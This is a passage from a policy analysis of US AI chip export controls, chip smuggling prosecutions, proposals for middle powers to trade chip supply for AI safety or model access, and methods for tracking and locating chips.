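- Tier 2 was most of the world, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the EU, and its buyers faced quotas.
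- Tier 3 covered China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could get almost nothing.

BIS set the quotas in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. BIS would normally approve licences for a Tier 2 country until its total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, and refuse them beyond that. The quota equalled roughly 50,000 H100s, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. A single company could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's quota.

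Operators of larger data centres had to become "validated end users". An operator from a Tier 1 country could apply once and then build in most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. If Microsoft had owned a million identical chips, for example, it could have placed at most 250,000 outside Tier 1 countries, including no more than 70,000 in a Tier 2 country such as India.

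Operators from Tier 2 had to apply separately for each country. Their quotas were larger than the ordinary ones and rose every quarter, but BIS meant to keep them about a year behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models.

Authorised operators had to protect their buildings and networks, vet their staff and suppliers, and keep records for audits. BIS (2025) required them to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud data. Tier 2 applicants also had to disclose their dealings with governments and armed forces in embargoed countries, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a government notice to exporters. The rule also placed restrictions on renting computing power to Tier 3 customers, who could otherwise use the chips without importing them.

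In the rule, BIS also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The restriction applied to private weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including models trained abroad on chips under US rules. It did not cover published weights, or private models weaker than the best published one. A developer could therefore have escaped the control by publishing its model's weights for everyone, including users in China. This exemption is reasonable in a rule against theft, because anyone can already download published weights, but a safety rule would need to do almost the opposite.

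BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the controls partly by the danger that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not require anyone to test models for those abilities.

Most of the obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The guidelines for data-centre operators were still in the federal code in June 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to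 Part 748*. BIS formally withdrew most of the scheme that November, when it issued its rule on remote access. The Diffusion Rule is therefore a useful design for conditions of supply, but it provides no evidence of whether operators would have complied.

### Bargains with the Gulf states

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration announced the withdrawal, and his officials began negotiating with Gulf governments individually. On 15 May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

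In return, the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. The United States issued the first licences only in the autumn, after the UAE had made firmer plans for matching investment, according to Bloomberg. Those licences did not include G42.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee. Saudi Arabia had promised heavy investment in the United States, and the approval came as its crown prince visited Washington. The department published few details of the security terms, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict they are.

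An earlier Gulf deal did include terms on how companies should develop AI. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, that included commitments on "responsible AI". The companies did not publish the full agreement. G42 had also agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and the agreement's best-known effect was to move G42 away from Chinese suppliers.

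### Paying for access to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales to China of the H20 and the MI308, chips they had weakened to satisfy earlier export controls. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had issued no regulation to carry it out. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

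In December 2025, Trump offered a better chip, the H200, for a 25 percent share. BIS changed its licensing policy the following month. *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, an online guide, explains that BIS now considers individual applications for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, but only if the chips ship directly from the United States. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them.

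The requirement to ship from the United States helps the government collect its share. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they must first enter the United States, where the government can charge a 25 percent import tariff instead of an export fee. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the licence allows. This testing does not cover AI models. Other terms exclude military users and limit shipments to China to half the volume of the same product sold in the United States.

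By late February 2026 the US government had approved small quantities of chips for China, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. The Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and American conditions had little influence over buyers whose own government was prepared to refuse the imports.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where AI chips go after they leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the main verification options as inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chip that reveal roughly where it is.

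The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal background, points out that the bill would let the Commerce Department choose any one of the methods and would give the department up to a year after enactment to require it. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would give a smuggler time to prepare. The text she quotes supports both points. The bill also applies only to chips sent to, or moved within, a foreign country, so it would give inspectors no new information about the data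 centres that American developers run at home.

In early December 2026, the bill was one of three chip-security measures senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott's support for tighter chip controls improved its chances of inclusion, but Congress had left another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill a year earlier.

### Enforcement and smuggling

A person who deliberately breaks US export controls can face up to 20 years in prison. Each set of conditions also has, or would have, its own checks and a faster way to punish a company.

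| Conditions | Who checks | Most direct penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS, through reports and audits | Loss of authorisation to receive chips | None, as BIS never enforced it |
| Gulf agreements | BIS, through the companies' reports | Delay or refusal of licences | Delay over investment in 2025; no publicly known security penalty |
| H200 sales to China | BIS and independent laboratories | Refusal of a licence | No publicly known penalty |
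| Chip Security Act | Exporters, by methods the Commerce Department would choose | Ordinary export penalties | None, as it is not law |

Prosecutors have mainly brought criminal cases against people accused of smuggling chips without a licence. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the pleas on 8 December, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

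Prosecutors brought a far larger case in March 2026. They charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters. They did not charge the company. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, about as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire Tier 2 country over three years.

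The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the smugglers used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Evidently inspectors need to do more than count servers, and they would at least have to check serial numbers and switch some of the machines on. A signal from a working chip would be harder to fake with a dummy server.

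On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that he paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and helped send them to China. He faces up to 30 years in prison (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Prosecutors call him and one earlier defendant fugitives, while the Super Micro co-founder awaits trial.

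The Megaspeed investigation has been slow. American officials first noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). That August, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS agents on the case and said a senior Commerce official had given permission. The agents declined to meet him, and the official told them to follow the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could compromise the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). A foreign supplier that relied on BIS to enforce its conditions would be exposed to the same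 kind of corporate pressure.

Prosecutors have brought cases along other routes too:

- In March 2026 they accused three people of trying to send chips to China through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026)).
- In August, Taiwan charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "central figure".
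- In October, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

These are mostly unproven allegations, and prosecutions cannot show how many chips smugglers moved undetected. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A range that wide means the US government had no reliable way to know where its most sensitive exports were. US officials have also found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026).

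The smuggling record gives less reason to doubt that conditions on American AI developers could be enforced. Smugglers hide behind small companies that they can abandon, whereas the largest developers are well known and their data centres are too big to conceal. An inspector could find most of these developers' chips fairly easily, but would still have difficulty checking how the developers used them.

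### Why so few conditions concern the models

Almost all the American conditions are about diversion, theft, investment or money. The main exceptions are the control on model weights, the promises in the Microsoft agreement, and a policy that BIS announced in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that exporters must look into whether a customer will use the chips to train a model for someone in China or another embargoed country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy restricts training only for certain users and purposes, so other developers can train any model and release it without testing it.

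Part of the reason is legal, since BIS licenses goods that leave the United States or move between foreign countries, while American developers use most of their chips at home. When the Biden administration wanted those developers to report on their largest training runs and safety tests, it used the Defense Production Act instead. Its 2023 order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure BIS later used for model weights. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

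His administration has since kept model testing separate from chip exports. Executive Order 14409 created a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes this as continuing a voluntary approach to regulation. The US government would be in an awkward position if it required foreign chip buyers to accept model tests that American developers could decline. It also wants other countries to build on American chips and models, and each extra condition gives them a reason to consider Chinese ones.

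An AI chip made in Hsinchu for a data centre in Texas is an export under Taiwanese law, so Taiwan's government could in principle attach a condition to it that BIS could not.

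## Proposals to withhold chips in exchange for AI safety or access to AI models

Researchers and commentators have gone much further than any government in planning how chip supplies could influence American AI. The earlier proposals were mainly about safety, but attention shifted to securing access to American AI after June 2026, when the US government abruptly cut foreigners off from two of the most capable models. Both aims would need roughly the same countries, but pursuing one could easily undermine the other.

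### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) proposed a treaty for AI chips based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts its members' exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. A country that later met the standards could start buying again.

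The agency would grow out of the government institutes that test AI models and the international AI summits that began in 2023. It would set safety standards and monitor whether countries applied them, and each country would enforce them through its own regulator. Belfield suggests starting with models trained on at least 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to assess the risks before training, protect the model against theft, report how they used their data centres and eventually pass independent tests before release. Belfield treats international inspections of data centres as a distant goal, since the IAEA took more than a decade to agree its standard inspection terms.

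Belfield argues that the agreement needs active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. All of them could suffer if someone trained a dangerous model elsewhere. They would also not want developers to escape regulation by moving to a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven. Other countries would join mainly to keep buying chips.

The threat of losing supplies depends on chips going out of date quickly, so that nobody can stockpile them for long. Belfield cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a forecast that the largest training run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. At that growth rate, about 3.7 times a year, a developer that could not expand for two years would be limited to training runs about a fourteenth the size of its rivals'. The real gap would probably be smaller, because some of the growth comes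 from longer training runs rather than new chips.

The threat of withholding chips works best on a single country or company that would fall behind the others. If suppliers cut off all American developers together, none would fall behind another American company, and the US government would worry mainly about China catching up.

Belfield expected the United States to lead. His proposed agreement builds on the American export controls of October 2022, and he wrote before President Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting large training runs. Read strictly, the agreement would stop Taiwan from exporting advanced chips to the United States if it lacked adequate regulation. The other members would probably not enforce that rule against the country that organised the group.

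One of the three objections Belfield discusses is that the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. He replies that existing export controls already do so, and that there was fairly little smuggling. His claim about smuggling now looks weaker, given the later estimate that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Another objection is that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that divides the world into those allowed advanced AI and those not, as critics have long said of the NPT. Belfield accepts that this is a real drawback.

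The third objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield answers that current American policy gives China no way to earn access to the best chips, whereas his agreement would. This was a good reply in 2024, but it is weaker now that the United States has offered China the H200 in return for a share of the revenue, with no safety condition.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

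A plan published in 2025 would have middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China, form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. The plan is based on the fear that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lead that no one else can close. Without such a coalition, according to the plan, middle powers may have to resort to the "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping that it will respect their sovereignty if it wins the race.

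The coalition would press other countries to join a system for verifying that nobody was building superintelligence, such as the one in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous AI research outside the system, members would tighten these controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would state in advance which research triggered which penalty, and all members would impose the penalties together.

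In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous AI research like an imminent armed attack and let members claim a right of self-defence. Few governments would accept such a broad reading of international law, and the clause could deter those that only wanted export controls, because joining would mean formally accepting that they might attack a nuclear power.

The treaty would take effect once its members had 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. This threshold is meant to be high enough to put pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one. Until then, governments could sign without having to impose costly sanctions or provoke the United States and China.

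The population requirement would be harder to meet. The four chokepoint holders have about 7 percent of world GDP and less than 3 percent of the world's population. Adding the rest of the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia would bring the coalition to about 30 percent of GDP but only a tenth of the population. In practice it would need India or several other large developing countries, and none of them has much control over chip supplies.

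The thresholds also do not guarantee that the coalition would control enough of the chip supply. India, Britain and the EU would together meet both thresholds without Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. The treaty could then take effect while TSMC continued to supply American developers, and Dutch controls on new chipmaking machines would limit only how fast TSMC could expand.

### How much of the supply chain a coalition needs

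Both proposals depend on the argument that a partial coalition is enough if it includes the right countries. Making an AI chip requires every step in the supply chain, so a group that controls even one essential step can eventually stop production. Belfield compares this favourably with nuclear trade, where each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

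The argument is convincing about stopping production. But making supply conditional also requires the coalition to keep delivering chips to buyers that comply, which takes control of the whole supply chain. Belfield's group could do this with the United States as a member. A coalition without it would depend on American design software, etching machines and EUV light sources. If Washington withheld those, the coalition's own members would soon run short of chips too.

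This matters less for the 2025 plan, which aims above all to stop a particular kind of research and so might accept a general shortage of AI chips. A government that wanted AI companies to keep working under supervision would find the same shortage much harder to defend, especially to its own chipmakers.

### Timing, retaliation and defection

Neither proposal would be quick to carry out. Belfield says that building the institutions could take decades, although governments could start with useful measures such as a registry of advanced chips. The 2025 plan gives more weight to the danger of delay. It argues that trade pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early, but that a superpower close to superintelligence would accept almost any temporary loss to build it first. The plan would therefore have the treaty take effect before most of the world has joined.

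That answer covers the threshold for starting the treaty but not how long it would take to reach it. Canada negotiated for two years and then withheld uranium for about a year before countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons agreed to terms. Negotiating new red lines for AI research with India and dozens of other governments would probably take longer.

The plan relies on joint penalties to reduce the danger of retaliation. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chipmaking machines, the United States could focus its retaliation on ASML. It would have to punish all the countries involved or choose a few if 40 of them imposed the same controls on the same day. The pipeline dispute of 1982 offers some support for this approach, since Reagan's sanctions failed when the main European governments resisted together.

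But Washington could single out a few allies. It has treated allies differently before, exempting Japan and the Netherlands from its 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment but not Taiwan or South Korea. It could offer one ally lower tariffs while threatening to hold up weapons deliveries to another. In 1982 each European government also had companies with contracts to protect, whereas the benefits of an AI safety treaty would be spread across the world and hard for any one government to show its voters.

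The drafters expect the coalition's trade restrictions on former members to deter defection more strongly as the coalition grows. They also hope that one superpower might eventually join to isolate the other, which would then join too. This could work for a large coalition, but a small one would have little trade to withhold from a member that left, and American inducements would be most effective while the coalition was small.

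### A Dutch proposal without a treaty

In mid-2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI work is peaceful, safe, sustainable and "democratically controlled". Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. Van Gerven (2026) shared their concerns in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* but argued that only international agreements could set meaningful limits on AI.

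Terafab is an unusually suitable target because Musk also controls the company that makes the Grok models. A Dutch condition on his factory would apply directly to an AI developer's owner, whereas Dutch conditions would reach most American developers only through their chip suppliers. ASML would also lose little by refusing to sell to him, as long as other chipmakers wanted the same machines.

It would not restrict his current models, which run on chips he could keep buying from other factories. The standard is also too vague for a licensing official to apply, because "democratically controlled" could describe any company that obeys the laws of a democracy, or almost none of today's developers.

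### The cutoff of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

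Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but that the company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

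European politicians reacted angrily. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Politicians from the centre to the far right called for Europe to control its own AI. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, disagreed, saying Europe was "better off without these models" because of the risk of cyberattacks.

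The EU opened talks with the White House about restoring access. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). No European government is publicly known to have threatened to withhold anything in return. The Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica group the same month, and the EU is also a signatory, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine*.

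The immediate harm was limited, because European companies could still use OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 and the loss of access lasted less than three weeks. The order mattered more as a precedent, because it showed that the US government could withdraw a commercial AI model from every ally within hours without publishing its reasons.

### Pooling chokepoints

After the shutdown, Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that middle powers bargain together for access. The writer Guy W-J's summary of her proposal in *The Future's Not Set* lists what they could bargain with: ASML's machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise.

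Guy W-J supports the idea even though he thinks ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage by itself. He attributes this to American strength in security, finance and trade, and hopes that a group could withstand pressure that would defeat one member. He also compares the proposal's cost with the $500 billion that the policy writer Anton Leicht estimated for building an allied rival to the best American models. Both projects would need a coalition that the United States could not break up. If bargaining failed, Guy W-J argues, the same coalition could still build the model, having lost little by trying the cheaper option first.

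The cost comparison leaves out retaliation. An attempt to bargain could provoke tariffs or a ban on American parts, which might leave the members with less money and trust for the larger project.

Some of the listed assets would also have an effect much sooner than others. South Korea could disrupt American data centres within months by withholding memory, but if Germany withheld industrial data, American developers would mainly lose future business. The list omits Taiwan, although losing TSMC would hurt American AI companies more than losing any other supplier. Taiwan may be too dependent on American protection to join.

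Some EU members have the same problem. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* points out that Eastern European countries need American troops to deter Russia and might give in during a dispute over AI models. A threat from all 27 members could therefore be weaker than one from the Netherlands and a few willing partners.

### Threatening to supply China

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a "chips for frontier access" deal. Middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips. In return, their companies would get American models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. Forethought argues that middle powers must back this deal with a credible threat to turn to China and sell it chips and equipment instead. It admits that the idea is far outside normal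 political debate.

Under the proposal, allies would demand a kill switch, a way to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise of access once it no longer needed allied chips. The US government would almost certainly refuse, since no country readily gives foreigners the power to destroy its most valuable infrastructure.

Arend Jan Boekestijn, a Dutch historian and former member of parliament, made a similar case while Dutch ministers were campaigning against the MATCH Act. Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, argues that the United States should get no more ASML machines unless Europe gets the best American AI models. His preferred deal would guarantee models and AI chips for Europe and machines, maintenance and upgrades for the United States, and both would agree on export restrictions for China. If the United States refused,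 he would have the Dutch talk secretly to Xi Jinping about exchanging some ASML machines for critical minerals.

Boekestijn describes the June order without mentioning that Washington had lifted it five months earlier, which makes the case for immediate retaliation look stronger than it was. He doubts that the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, because refusing to supply a model does not meet the definition of coercion. He also says Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation. A safety condition might have a better legal basis, since EU law lets member states control exports on public security grounds.

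He also concedes that Washington could block exports of the light sources ASML needs from San Diego, which is an especially serious problem for any plan to sell EUV machines to China instead. Older machines would be easier to supply, but China already buys some, so Beijing would value the offer less and it would worry Washington less.

The threat is even less believable from other holders. Taiwan would hardly arm China, its likely attacker, and Japan has been in a bitter dispute with China since late 2025. South Korean companies have large factories in China, but they need annual American licences to equip them.

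### Leicht's and Caffarra's doubts

Leicht agrees that middle powers need something to offer, but he would rather they be useful than make threats. In an essay on bottlenecks, he recommends that they invest in industries that AI growth depends on, such as lithography and robotics, and negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of a June 2026 interview, calls this "an imperfect fix" because the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild the same industries at home.

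In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed that countries build data centres for American AI companies. A country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would ask for a contract promising it the same models that American customers get. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington against export limits. Leicht prefers this to a deal with the US government because the government can bring unrelated disputes into the talks, as it did when it brought up food standards during technology negotiations with Britain.

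On 19 June, Leicht called the Fable shutdown a "red herring" because Americans had lost the model too, so a promise of equal access would not have helped. A week later, some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did, which is closer to the unequal treatment he worries about. He accepts that data centres alone would not secure access to such restricted models, and that foreign users would also have to meet American security standards.

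Tom Reed, his interviewer, mentioned a Wired report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix, the leading supplier of HBM. If the report is right, SK Hynix's role in supplying memory for American AI did not protect its sister company.

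Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, objects to the idea that Europe can trade its way to secure access to AI models. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she mainly criticizes the proposal that European manufacturers open their factories and data to American models in return for a share of the profits. She argues that profits go to whoever has better alternatives, that a factory dependent on one company's model would have no alternatives, and that no long-term contract would protect it as circumstances changed. She also thinks Europe needs American models less than their promoters claim, because freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap.

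ASML is in a stronger position than the factories she describes because customers are competing for its machines, but her doubts about contracts still apply. If the Dutch government traded machines for model access and the Americans broke the deal, it could hold back later deliveries. However, machines already delivered would keep working for years, while a new restriction could cut off access to a model the day it was imposed.

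### Where access and safety conflict

The June shutdown was one of the few times a government had forced a leading AI company to withdraw a model over a safety concern. The order was hasty, and Anthropic had good grounds to question the evidence. But apart from a few politicians such as Salla, European leaders mostly complained about losing the model. Their governments might well support stricter testing in principle but resist it when it delayed a product their companies used.

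A government that bargains for access to American models benefits if developers keep releasing more powerful ones, so it would gain less from that access if it also persuaded them to pause. Forethought proposes that middle powers seek access but also ask for a slowdown if the United States seemed about to dominate the world, by which time they would have helped supply the chips that put it in that position.

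Using the leverage for one aim also makes it harder to use for the other. Under Boekestijn's deal, Europe would promise the United States a steady supply of machines. If an American company later trained a model that Dutch officials thought dangerous, they could not withhold machines without breaking the promise and risking Europe's access. To keep that option, they would need to write a safety exception into the original deal, and Washington would probably want more in return.

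A threat to supply China makes the conflict worse because it gives American officials a reason to build AI faster and reject any limit that might let China catch up. Carrying out the threat would give China more computing power and might make both countries race harder. It would also destroy the basis of Belfield's agreement, which requires suppliers to refuse chips to any country that has not accepted safety rules. Forethought lists pressure for a pause as an advantage of stronger middle powers and more intense racing as a disadvantage.

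A chokepoint holder could serve both aims by asking American developers to let its own government experts test new models before release. Anthropic has promised the US government this kind of access, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. Testers would learn early what a model could do, which would help their country prepare its defences, and they could report dangerous flaws in time for the developer to fix them. This is a much smaller request than a limit on training, so the holder might get it without threatening a cutoff.

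## Which AI safety commitments a chip supplier could check and enforce

A supplier that persuaded American developers to accept outside testing, or any other safety condition, would still have to check whether they complied. Some commitments concern things a foreign government can count or photograph, such as chips and buildings. Others concern what happens inside a company's computers or meetings, and for those the supplier could end up relying on a promise, as Canada did with India's research reactor.

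### A test with three parts

A commitment suits a condition of supply if it passes three tests:

- Visibility: the supplier can see a breach, or would probably hear of one.
- Proof: the supplier can demonstrate the breach to allies, courts and the developer's own government.
- Timing: stopping supply hurts the developer soon enough to matter.

A supplier needs proof of a violation that it can show its allies. An informant might tell an intelligence agency that a company was training a forbidden model, but the agency could not publish the evidence without exposing the informant. Allies would then have to join a costly cutoff without seeing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to a partial solution from nuclear inspections, which is to treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. The supplier would then only have to show that the company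 had turned inspectors away.

Whether a chip cutoff can work in time depends on how long the breach lasts and how long the cutoff takes to have an effect. An unregistered data centre remains in breach until someone registers it, so even slow pressure may work. But if a developer publishes a dangerous model, withholding chips from the developer afterwards will not undo the release.

### Counting chips from the factory

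A chip registry gives each chip an identity and tracks it from the factory until it is destroyed. The manufacturer records the first buyer, and later owners report every sale or move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to accounting for nuclear material. It also notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so the records need to start in only a few places.

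Taiwan and South Korea would be well placed to start tracking AI chip production. TSMC knows how many processors it makes for each designer, and SK Hynix and Samsung know how many memory stacks they sell. Each processor model uses a fixed number of stacks, so officials could compare the two sets of records to look for undeclared production.

Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory, because many pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that governments could introduce within about a year. It rates checks on export paperwork as low in effectiveness, because a moderately capable smuggler can forge the documents.

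The United States has no central registry of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that outside researchers have nonetheless traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. These gaps matter less for monitoring the largest American developers, which buy their chips openly.

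### Locating chips by signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be. To check that it is there, a supplier could use the time a signal takes to reach it and return:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
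4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance, since light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

This method can prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one, because the owner can always add delay. A fast private line can also make a chip seem closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that if someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place. A chip stored in a warehouse cannot answer at all. The method is cheap, however. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5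 million a year to run the servers.

Location checks moved from prototype to commercial use in 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes software that estimates which country a chip is in from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia first announced the software as an optional service, but on 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, a tiny share of the world total.

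A foreign supplier could not use this system to monitor American developers without Nvidia's cooperation, or at least its permission for the chips to respond to someone else's servers. Nvidia owns the servers and the results, and neither its new requirement nor the proposed Chip Security Act covers data centres inside the United States.

### Sending inspectors

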